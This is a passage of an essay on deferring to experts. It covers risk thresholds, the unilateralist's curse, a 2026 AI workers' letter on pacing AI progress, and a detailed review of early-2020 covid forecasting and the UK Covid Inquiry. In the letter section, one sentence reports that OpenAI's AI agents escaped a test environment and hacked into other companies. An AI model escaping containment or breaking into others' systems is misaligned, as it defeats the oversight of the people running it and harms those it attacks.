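The two estimates also show why she changes her mind. If the panellists raise their figures to 1% without giving a reason, her all-things-considered estimate rises to about 2.5% and her impression stays at 20%. If one of them instead shows her that a virus couldn't spread in the way she had assumed, her impression falls to 15% and her all-things-considered estimate to about 1.7%. In the second case, other forecasters who had made the same assumption would know to check their own estimates.

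## When to act on one's own estimate

A forecaster can be very unsure how likely extinction is and still know what to do, because many decisions depend only on whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk, and the disaster would cause a loss L. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution lowers the expected loss from pL to (1 − r)pL, a saving of rpL. The saving exceeds the cost when

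p > C / (rL).

A ministry that would pay $1 million to save a life values the loss of all eight billion people at $8,000 trillion. Suppose an $800 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction. The programme is worth its cost if that risk is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38% and the median expert at 3%, so the ministry should approve the programme whichever estimate it believes. If the programme cost $8 trillion, the threshold would be 1%, and the ministry would have to choose between the two estimates. They lead to different decisions only if the programme costs between about $3 trillion and $24 trillion.

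Deference therefore matters only when the threshold falls inside the range of estimates, and sometimes not even then. The forecaster whose own impression is 20% faces a panel at 0.5%. If a 1% risk would make her change jobs, she should change as long as she gives her own impression more than 2.6% of the weight. Even a headcount of the twenty people gives it 5%. If she would need a 3% risk, she has to give her impression about 13% of the weight. With a headcount, she would then stay in her job, but she would change jobs if she gave her impression 22%, as she might for having worked from different material. It makes sense for her to work out the threshold before she spends much time on the weights. Someone who holds a range of probabilities can do the same, and has a clear answer if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

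People also disagree about C and r, often by more than they disagree about p. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 3% and thinks a precaution would remove a hundredth of it, while an optimist puts the risk at 0.38% and thinks the precaution would remove a tenth. The optimist expects a larger reduction in extinction risk (0.038 percentage points against 0.03), and so has the stronger reason to take the precaution. If a precaution would increase the danger, it is not justified at any value of p.

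In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, so a government can adopt them without consulting any forecaster. It needs an estimate to decide whether to adopt expensive policies and whether it can safely wait for a better estimate. Deciding whether to wait was also the difficulty in early 2020.

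### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The ministry counted only people alive now, but some people also count everyone who might ever be born. If that adds 10 million billion lives, a figure chosen only for illustration, the threshold for the $800 billion programme falls to about one in a billion. Hardly anyone could be confident that the risk is lower than that. The same reasoning would justify huge spending to prevent almost any imaginable disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternity in hell outweighs anything one gives up by believing.

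People who work on existential risk often reply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. At 0.38%, the $800 billion programme is worth its cost even if we count only the benefit to people alive today. That is a good answer for anyone who accepts such estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has good grounds for them.

Another reply is that remote possibilities tend to cancel out. If a measure has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, it may have about the same chance of causing it, just as there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. This reply deals with the most fanciful cases, but it doesn't work so well against the case for tracking asteroids, because astronomers understand how a warning would help.

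Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million, but people can divide a large risk into small ones that each fall below it. For example, a one-in-10-million daily chance of human extinction adds up to about 0.4% over a century. Others would cap how much any loss can count. A trillion further deaths would then add almost nothing to a loss already close to the cap, which is hard to accept.

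In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of offers, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome but makes the outcome vastly better. They argue that every way of responding has an unwelcome consequence. Someone who takes every offer ends up with a minuscule chance of something wonderful instead of a near certainty of something good. Someone who stops along the way turns down an enormous gain to avoid a slight extra risk. The remaining option is to prefer each offer to the one before and still prefer the first to the last, which is inconsistent.

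No reply is generally accepted. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by checking whether she would make the same decision if she counted only living people and used probabilities she can give some reason for. If she would, she doesn't have to settle the philosophical question first.

### When any one of several people can act

The calculation changes when several people could each take the same step and only one needs to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

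All twenty nations may want what is best for the world, but the one that acts is the one with the most favourable of the twenty estimates, and that estimate is probably too favourable. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

In their model, each agent's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the act is harmful by one unit and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. An agent will wrongly think the act beneficial if the error is more than one unit in its favour, which happens 16% of the time. If q is that chance and N agents judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

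1 − (1 − q)^N.

The harmful act goes ahead 58% of the time with five agents and 97% of the time with twenty, even if none of them is selfish or biased. The table shows how often it goes ahead if the same five agents use other rules.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any of the five may act | 58% |
| Only one of them, chosen arbitrarily, may decide | 16% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% |
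| They average their estimates and act if the average is above zero | 1% |

Agents who can't talk to one another can still reduce the danger by acting only when their estimate of the benefit reaches some margin above zero. Each agent's decision matters only if none of the others acts, so each should estimate the act's value on the assumption that all the others rate it lower. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for acts that are, before anyone evaluates them, as likely to be good as bad and typically one unit in size. With four agents, each should act only if they estimate the benefit at one unit or more. This cuts the chance that one of them does something harmful by one unit from 50% to 9%, while an act that is beneficial by one unit would still go ahead 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, accordingly objects to treating the curse as a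 problem for all agents, whether or not they allow for their own fallibility.

If the forecaster at 20% could impose some drastic precaution on everyone by herself, she would be in the position of the twentieth nation. If she acted on her own impression, she would be acting on the highest of twenty estimates. Moving to an all-things-considered estimate corrects for much of this, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. The twenty estimates average about 1.5%, so a strongly modest forecaster would believe she should go ahead, though the panel would vote against her by nineteen to one. Her own 20% accounts for two thirds of that average. She could reasonably recommend the precaution to a ministry, which can weigh her advice against the panel's, but she has a much weaker case for imposing it alone.

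### How far to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where any one member of a group could act alone or block the others. Members acting for the common good should become less willing to do either alone, by enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. They can share their evidence, adjust their estimates, or keep their estimates and let the group decide ("comply in action, defy in thought").

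A person could do this in several ways:

1. She could follow existing laws and customs, where these would stop lone action by anyone.
2. She could call for a vote among the people able to act, and abide by the result.
3. If a vote is impossible, she could imagine one and act only if she thinks she would win.

Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should have a vote. If three people could carry out a scheme that affects millions, consulting only those three seems wrong. Counting only those able to act may also skew the result, since others may have lacked the means because they thought the scheme was a bad idea and never prepared for it.

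The principle would have stopped some acts that many people now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others, and notes that a 2013 version of the paper conceded that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that another general reason for conforming would slow progress.

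Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone action may historically have done more good than harm. They suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset an excess of deference. They suspect that this excess has shrunk in science, where researchers now win prizes for being first. A comment on the post gives a better defence of Ellsberg. In the model, everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak would do harm.

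Another commenter, who worries that a majority may contain very few independent opinions, wants people to build their own models of the world but to act on a combination of many models.

The argument for conformity is strongest when one person can impose an irreversible act on everyone, and much weaker when others can undo it. Suppose people can reverse the harmful act quickly, so that it does a tenth of a unit of harm instead of a whole unit. At least one of the five agents will then act 95% of the time, because such a small harm is hard to detect in advance. But the expected loss is only about 0.1 units, compared with 0.58 for the irreversible act. Most warnings and research papers are of this kind, because other people can examine them and decide to do nothing. A false alarm still does harm, partly because people may ignore the next one.

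The unilateralist's curse also applies to refusals. If a precaution would do one unit of good but needs the consent of all five agents, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, though some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest misjudgement. A government that alone thinks a precaution is useless has the same reason to doubt itself as one that alone wants to cool the planet.

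### Arguing for one view and acting on another

Scott Sumner, the "worker ant" whom Lewis quotes, argues for his own economic theories but thinks that if he became dictator, he should carry out the policy economists in general support. Lewis agrees that somebody has to do the original work. If everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or learn that the experts were wrong.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer models in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates, like gamblers choosing between two slot machines. Each scientist uses the method that looks better to them and shares the result. If everyone hears every result at once, a run of bad luck can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and no one will collect the data that would correct the mistake. Groups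 choose the better method more often if some members hold strong initial opinions and take longer to give up, or if results spread slowly. When both are true, the disagreement can last too long.

His main example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

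Simple arithmetic shows why persistence helps. Suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one would cure 60%. If doctors abandon the new treatment whenever it cures fewer than five of the first ten patients, they will wrongly abandon it 17% of the time. If one stubborn doctor keeps using it until a hundred patients have had it, and everyone then decides, the chance of a mistake falls to about 2%. But if the new treatment cures only 40%, about nine fewer patients will be cured because the doctor persisted.

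In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues varied Zollman's assumptions and found that his conclusion about slow communication held mainly for small groups with little data and two methods of almost equal quality. His models also depend on feedback. Stubborn researchers can help a group find a better way of detecting new viruses because each trial produces a result, but no trial shows whether extinction has a 20% or a 0.5% chance of happening by 2100.

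### Working on a view one thinks is probably wrong

A researcher who defers to the consensus may believe that her own theory is probably false. Lewis doubts that most people could spend their lives on a theory they thought was a dead end. He suspects that people who do groundbreaking work generally have to be overconfident.

A researcher can reasonably work on an approach that they think is probably wrong. Suppose ten researchers agree that approach A to a problem has an 80% chance of being the right one and approach B has 20%. Each person working on the right approach has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten work on A, the group succeeds 78% of the time. If three of them switch to B, it succeeds 87% of the time, even though those three still agree that B is probably wrong. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this type of argument in 1990.

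All ten may still stay on A out of ambition. If they are equally likely to get the credit, each has about a 7.8% chance. The first person to move to B has only a 6% chance, but would expect 12% if she wrongly thought B was 40% likely to be right. Overconfidence would then lead her to do what is best for the group, as Lewis suspects. A funder could get the same result without overconfidence by paying someone to try B.

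Daoust addresses a related worry, that it is incoherent to keep using methods one considers inferior. If you score 80% on a test and a colleague scores 90%, you know that her methods are better, but you can't tell which of your answers to change unless you know hers. A juror who wanted to reason as the whole jury does would have to apply 99 people's standards to the evidence, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each.

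Lewis suggests that eccentric people could look for new ideas while others with better judgement evaluate them. This seems workable as long as the eccentrics don't also make the decisions. Sumner's rule that a dictator should carry out the expert consensus is harder to apply to extinction than to economics, because the experts may not have one. A dictator would still have to choose between the superforecasters and the specialists, or between two ways of averaging their estimates.

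### Choosing a research topic

A forecaster choosing a research topic mostly risks her own time and can change her mind later, so the unilateralist's curse hardly applies unless the work is dangerous. She should use her all-things-considered estimate to decide whether existential risk is worth her time. She can then use her own impression to choose a part of the field where she might find something others have missed.

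Suppose the new job would cost her $2 million in lost salary over her career, and she values lives as the ministry does. If she puts the risk at 2%, the job is worth taking if her work reduces that risk by at least one part in 80 million. At 0.5%, the reduction would have to be at least one part in 20 million. She almost certainly can't estimate her influence to within a factor of four, so finding out whether the work does any good matters more than deciding exactly how far to defer.

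Acting on fractions this small may look like Pascal's wager again, so it helps to consider the field as a whole. If a thousand researchers together remove 1% of the risk, each removes one part in 100,000 of it on average. A researcher should then ask whether one more person would add that much, and whether the field might be doing harm.

### Signing the 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI systems may soon take over AI research and might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such progress. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

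Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories weren't asking any company to slow down yet, so even a low estimate of the risk could justify signing. Suppose the tools would cost $1 billion and remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction. With the loss valued as before, they are worth building if the risk is above about 0.013%, which is far below both of the tournament's medians. If a slowdown would cost $2 trillion in delayed benefits and remove a fiftieth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.25%, and the median superforecaster and the median expert would disagree about whether it was worthwhile. These costs and fractions are invented, but the tools would surely cost much less than a slowdown.

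The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people could sign the letter because they only had to agree that the world should prepare, without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

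For the same reason, the number of signatures is weak evidence about how large the risk is. Mowshowitz concludes that many employees are terrified, and some clearly are, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could sign too. He also quotes Andrew Trask's count, in which the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The others may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen the letter. Many signatories will also have known that their chief executive or chief scientist had signed, so they may not all have decided independently.

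Nate Soares, who considers the danger much greater, complained that the letter was too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Closing a bridge does little harm, so the threshold for doing it is low, and 2% and 90% lead to the same decision. Stopping AI development would do far more, so Soares would have to argue that 2% is enough to justify that too.

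The forecaster would not be acting unilaterally if she signed the letter, because her signature has almost no effect by itself and governments would have to agree before anything happened. She can sign based on her all-things-considered estimate of 2%, and she could explain in the personal comments on the letter's website that her own research suggests 20%.

The companies themselves are more exposed to the curse, because it takes only one of them to release a dangerous system. According to the experts Nolan cites, a company that slowed down alone would also risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. That risk would remain even if all the companies judged the danger correctly, which is why the signatories want rules that apply to everyone. A company can still stop temporarily on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI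 paused its model training that July, after its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

### Releasing dangerous information

Someone who publishes dangerous information makes the decision for everyone, and no one can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a team of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the team want to keep it secret, but one member mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

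In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had decided not to publish the mechanism. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny. Their decision alone was enough to override those of the four governments, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

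Scientists have sometimes decided together whether to pursue or publish risky research. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and the following February a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines. In the early 2000s, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could misuse and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, and an author could still post a rejected paper online.

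A researcher who makes a dangerous discovery should therefore require more than her own judgement that publication would do good. If twenty laboratories could make the same discovery and each decides alone, one of them will almost certainly publish it, even if that would be harmful. She can consult a few trustworthy people or a body set up for the purpose. If consulting them would spread the secret too far, she can imagine how the other laboratories would vote on publication. She can publish later, provided the delay doesn't leave people undefended.

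Secrecy is worth less if others will soon make the discovery anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he told no one. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were finding the same thing. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

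The forecaster could face this problem too, if her 20% estimate depends on a way of making a virus more lethal that the panel hasn't thought of. She can publish the estimate without the method, but then readers couldn't check her main argument and should give her figure less weight. If she shows the method in confidence to two or three panellists and they raise their own estimates, reporting this would give everyone else some evidence that her argument is good.

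## Early 2020: warnings about the coronavirus and the decision to wait

People who had to decide in early 2020 how far to trust the authorities about a new virus soon learned whether they had chosen well, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction. Critics of epistemic modesty often cite those months. They say health officials urged calm while bloggers using spreadsheets could tell that a pandemic was coming.

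A modest person's beliefs about the coronavirus that winter would have depended on whom she deferred to. Officials announced risk levels and gave advice. Specialists in epidemics were often more worried in their published estimates and interviews than those announcements suggested.

### January: an emergency in China

Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who had studied new viruses for more than twenty years, was concerned early in 2020. In a book chapter that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence, he recalls that a journalist sent him a report from Wuhan on 7 January. It listed 59 suspected cases of an unexplained pneumonia, seven of them critical.

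On 23 January, Wuhan barred its residents from leaving. On 30 January, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest formal alarm. The next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), the United States declared its own emergency and announced a ban on entry by most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China.

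The official risk ratings sounded milder. On 30 January, Britain's four chief medical officers raised the risk from low to moderate, explaining that the danger to individuals hadn't changed but the government should plan for a wider outbreak. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called the immediate risk to the public low. Both ratings described the danger at that moment, when hardly anyone in either country had the virus. People who took them as forecasts for the spring misread them, though officials could have done more to prevent this.

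A modest reasoner at the end of January could have started from the WHO's record. Of the five such emergencies it had declared since 2009, only swine flu had become a pandemic. She might then have raised her estimate above one in five, because this virus was already spreading between people in several countries. She would have thought a pandemic quite possible, though less likely than not.

Some outsiders were at least as worried as the specialists. On 30 January the investor Balaji Srinivasan wondered on Twitter whether this was the pandemic that public-health experts had been predicting for years. He was early, but he was taking the experts' old warnings seriously, which someone who defers to experts could also have done.

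### February: the specialists grow more worried

On 11 February Gabriel Leung, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, said the virus could infect 60% of the world's population if it was not controlled. On 24 February Marc Lipsitch of Harvard said he expected 40% to 70% of people to catch it within a year. Modellers at Imperial College London had estimated that about 1% of infected people would die. At that rate, Lipsitch's range implies between 270,000 and 470,000 deaths in a country of 67 million people.

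The British government had similar numbers. Its "reasonable worst case" was that 80% of the population would be infected, which at the same death rate means about 540,000 deaths. But a reasonable worst case is a planning figure, and officials may have found it easy to treat as unlikely. The government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, was also slower than Imperial to commit to fatality estimates. According to a modeller's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Imperial's report dates from 11 February, while SPI-M-O's consensus statement first included fatality estimates after 1 March.

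Jeremy Farrar, who sat on the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), has suggested that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may explain the slow pace. Officials had prepared for up to 65,000 deaths, but by his account fewer than 300 people died, and critics accused the government of overreacting. In a book extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Farrar wonders whether this made Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, wary of a second false alarm. Learning from false alarms is a reasonable use of the outside view, but one mild pandemic is a very small sample.

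On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US CDC, told Americans to prepare for serious disruption to daily life. President Trump contradicted her the next day, saying that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. Also on 26 February, Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medicine.

LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, has a reputation for having seen the pandemic coming. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that the site's most prominent warning of late February appeared on the 28th, after those from the CDC and Canada. The number of posts about the virus then rose sharply in early March, as alarm was growing everywhere else. Individual members may have prepared sooner, but a reader who simply followed the CDC would have been warned no later than one who relied on LessWrong's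 most prominent posts.

By the last week of February, someone who deferred to specialists would have thought a pandemic more likely than not, while someone who looked only at the posted ratings might still have thought it improbable. Even a 50% chance of a pandemic that infected half the population and killed 1% of those infected gave the average person a 1 in 400 risk of dying, which was far more than enough to justify buying a few weeks' food.

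### March: from mitigation to suppression

Britain began March with a policy of mitigation, slowing the virus enough for hospitals to cope but not stopping it. According to the BBC, the plan until the middle of the month was to produce a manageable wave over the summer. The alternative was suppression, which meant cutting contact between people so sharply that infections fell, then keeping them low until a vaccine or treatment arrived. British advisers had a serious argument for mitigation, which was that most people could still catch the virus after it was suppressed in spring, and a second wave might come in winter, when hospitals are busiest.

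Simple arithmetic shows that Britain had too few intensive care beds for the plan. If 60% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those people needed ten days in intensive care, they would need about four million days of care in total. For 5,000 beds to be enough, the wave would have to last 800 days, even if every bed were available and patients arrived at a steady rate. To get through the wave in four months, Britain would have needed almost seven times as many beds.

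Many people outside public health were making calculations like this. Tomas Pueyo, who worked for an online education company, published an essay on 10 March urging governments to act at once, and tens of millions of people read it.

The WHO declared an emergency six weeks before it first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and the word "pandemic" had no comparable legal force. The word also describes how far a disease has already spread, so people can decline to use it while expecting the worst. The 11 March date is therefore a poor example for the critics who cite it as proof that informed amateurs were ahead of the experts.

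The government's estimate of how far Britain's epidemic was behind Italy's is a better example for the critics. On 12 March the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week, and its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said Britain was about four weeks behind. Britain had reported ten deaths by then. Italy had reached that number around 25 February, so judging by reported deaths alone, the gap was little more than two weeks.

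Opinion then shifted quickly toward stronger measures. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than previously estimated. On 14 March more than 200 scientists, few of them specialists in epidemics, published a letter asking for stronger measures. Imperial's modellers reported on 16 March that even the best mitigation would probably result in about 250,000 deaths and would require about eight times the available intensive care capacity. That day the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home.

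In the second week of March, a modest reasoner had to decide which experts to defer to. If she had deferred to Britain's official advisers, she would have accepted mitigation until about the 16th. If she had given foreign specialists equal weight, she would have doubted the British plan a week or two sooner, because a WHO mission had concluded in late February that China's strict measures were working, and Italy had locked down the whole country on 9 March. The outsiders who demanded suppression were about a week ahead of someone who followed the British advisers, but hardly ahead of someone who also counted foreign specialists. When infections double every three or four days, a week's delay means about four times as many of them.

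Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, doubted the official plan and was in a position to act on his doubts. He told MPs in May 2021 that he had been frightened of telling Boris Johnson the plan was wrong, because he might be mistaken and talk Johnson into a disaster. He said he bitterly regretted not raising the alarm sooner. By November 2025 he was putting more of the blame on the experts. In a statement reported by the BBC, he said they had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions and had advised against any serious restrictions.

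Cummings was defending his own conduct in both accounts, but the fear he described in 2021 is natural for a modest person in power. It was a good reason not to impose a plan of his own, but a much weaker reason not to demand that somebody recheck the official plan that week, since a recheck would have done almost no harm if he had been wrong.

### What the Inquiry found about delay

Heather Hallett, the retired judge chairing the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called the response of Britain's four governments "too little, too late" and February a "lost month" in the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) adds that in February Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, and that government activity slowed over the school half-term holiday.

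According to Hallett, all four governments knew about the 80% worst case and failed to act with any urgency. They relied partly on the health department's misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared. The department was vouching for its own preparations, and deferring to a body that is assessing itself needs a better justification than deferring to a virologist.

Hallett thinks that by 23 March the governments had to lock down, but only because of their own earlier failures. If they had introduced the measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter, or possibly unnecessary. She doesn't recommend lockdowns in general.

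The Inquiry's best-known finding is that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Its executive summary said that modelling had "established" this. The percentage came from Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and a paper by his colleagues, and the Inquiry worked out the number of deaths. The two figures imply that about 48,000 people actually died in the first wave.

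Britain's statistics regulator objected to this in February 2026. Ed Humpherson wrote to the Inquiry, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), that "established" overstated how certain anyone could be about a model's result. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model assumed both sets of measures began a week earlier, the voluntary ones on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March would therefore not have been enough to save those 23,000 people. The government would also have had to act on 9 March, when its advisers still thought that Britain was about a month behind Italy.

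The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah (2026), accepted in a reply under the same title that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and that the paper hadn't made its assumption about the voluntary measures clear. He defended the finding that the lockdown came a week late, saying Hallett had based it on all the evidence rather than one model. In the passage he quotes, she accepts "the consensus of the evidence before it". Her conclusion about timing is therefore also partly based on deference to witnesses, who by then knew how the spring had turned out.

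Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact (described in Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). A column in UnHerd (2025) even denied that the lockdowns had saved lives. It cited one study that found no such effect worldwide and others that found an increase in overall deaths in Britain.

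The direction of the Inquiry's estimate is easier to defend than its size. When infections are doubling every few days, fewer people will be infected in that wave if people reduce their contacts a week earlier. But the figure of 23,000 covers only the period to 1 July. Some of the people spared in the spring might have died in the next wave, before they could be vaccinated, and the figure doesn't account for any deaths the restrictions caused.

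### Groupthink among the advisers

In 2024 the Inquiry's first report, on preparations before the pandemic, found that "groupthink" often undermined the advice ministers received. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, praises SAGE's work during the pandemic and recommends including dissenters to guard against groupthink. She reports that Vallance and Whitty picked the first experts in consultation with SAGE's staff, and that Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose people already known. Leon Danon, who sat on SPI-M-O, thought that modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had dominated that group and made its advice less robust.

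A modest reasoner should therefore give SAGE's agreement less weight than its size suggests. Whitty's defence was that a much larger group would have had less chance to argue about the science. That is probably true of a meeting, but anyone could still ask more experts for their estimates in writing.

The BBC's summary of the hearings describes SAGE as dominated by specialists in infectious disease, with no formal way to weigh harm to education or mental health. Someone who deferred to SAGE about how fast the virus would spread would have had much less reason to defer to it about whether a lockdown would do more good than harm.

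The evidence of John Edmunds, another modeller, shows how advisers and politicians can defer to each other. He told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he wasn't sure that politicians would accept such radical measures. Ministers, meanwhile, kept saying they were "following the science". They were treating advice shaped by the modellers' guesses about what ministers would tolerate as a scientific judgement. A member of the public who trusted both groups would have counted them as two sources when they amounted to barely one. Hallett recommends that governments tell their advisers what they are trying to achieve, which would make this mistake less likely.

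### How well experts and the public forecast

Two research projects measured forecasts systematically. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020, each person answered four numerical questions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, giving a best guess and a range they were 75% sure would contain the right answer.

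If people had judged their uncertainty well, three of their four ranges would have contained the answer on average. The experts averaged 1.8, and they substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. The public did much worse, with about one in eight of their ranges containing the answer, and about one in six among the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test.

This supports deferring to experts over the average person, or the average numerate person, but not fully trusting the experts' stated confidence. Someone who saw an expert's 75% range that April should have given it roughly a 45% chance of containing the true value. The study can't show whether the bloggers were worth listening to in February, because it began after the lockdown and its laypeople were ordinary members of the public, few of whom would have spent weeks reading about epidemics.

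Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease thirteen times between February and May 2020, mainly about the outbreak in the United States, and took the plain average of their probabilities. As the argument for pooling implies, the average was more consistently accurate than any single expert, even though some individual usually beat it on a given question.

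Pooling the experts' forecasts couldn't correct an error that nearly all of them shared. In the survey of 16–17 March, they expected the United States to have reported about 20,000 cases by 29 March, and the number was over 120,000. Testing was expanding quickly, so some of the extra cases were infections that laboratories would previously have missed. Even so, a modest reasoner who adopted the experts' average would have been wrong by a factor of six within two weeks. The experts' forecasts of deaths were better. That spring they expected American deaths from the virus in 2020 to be in the low hundreds of thousands, and the total was about 350,000.

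### Outsiders who expected very little

People who credit outsiders with foreseeing the pandemic tend to forget the outsiders who underestimated it. On 16 March 2020, the law professor Richard Epstein published an essay that forecast about 500 deaths in the United States. He said soon afterwards that he had meant 5,000. US deaths passed 500 in about a week and 5,000 in early April, and by the end of the year they were 70 times his corrected forecast.

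Epstein argued that the experts were wrong because their models ignored how people would adapt and because the virus would become milder as it evolved. People did adapt, which is partly why the experts' worst cases didn't happen. But he greatly overestimated the effect, and his essay circulated among officials in Washington while they were deciding what to do.

Elon Musk made a similar error on 19 March, when he predicted that the United States would probably have close to no new cases by the end of April. At the end of April it was recording more than 20,000 a day. Experts made such errors too. John Ioannidis, an eminent epidemiologist at Stanford, calculated on 17 March that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, about 10,000 people would die. He presented this as one possibility among several and stressed how poor the data were, but the country passed that number too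 in early April.

Pueyo and Epstein, neither of them an epidemiologist, published their essays within a week of each other. Both wrote confidently and argued that the authorities had overlooked something. A reader who had decided to trust clever outsiders would still have had to choose between them. The evidence from Italy favoured Pueyo, but so did most epidemiologists outside Britain, so a reader who deferred to experts would have chosen him too.

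### Lewis against the amateur epidemiologists

Gregory Lewis, the defender of strong modesty, had trained in medicine and public health before he turned to biological risks. *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him, published on 17 April 2020. He said that many effective altruists had recognised the danger well before most people and had tried to be useful. But he complained that much of their discussion was so bad that people who knew the subject were giving up on it, and that he had nearly done so himself. He thought it a bad sign that people who knew more about the subject thought less of the community.

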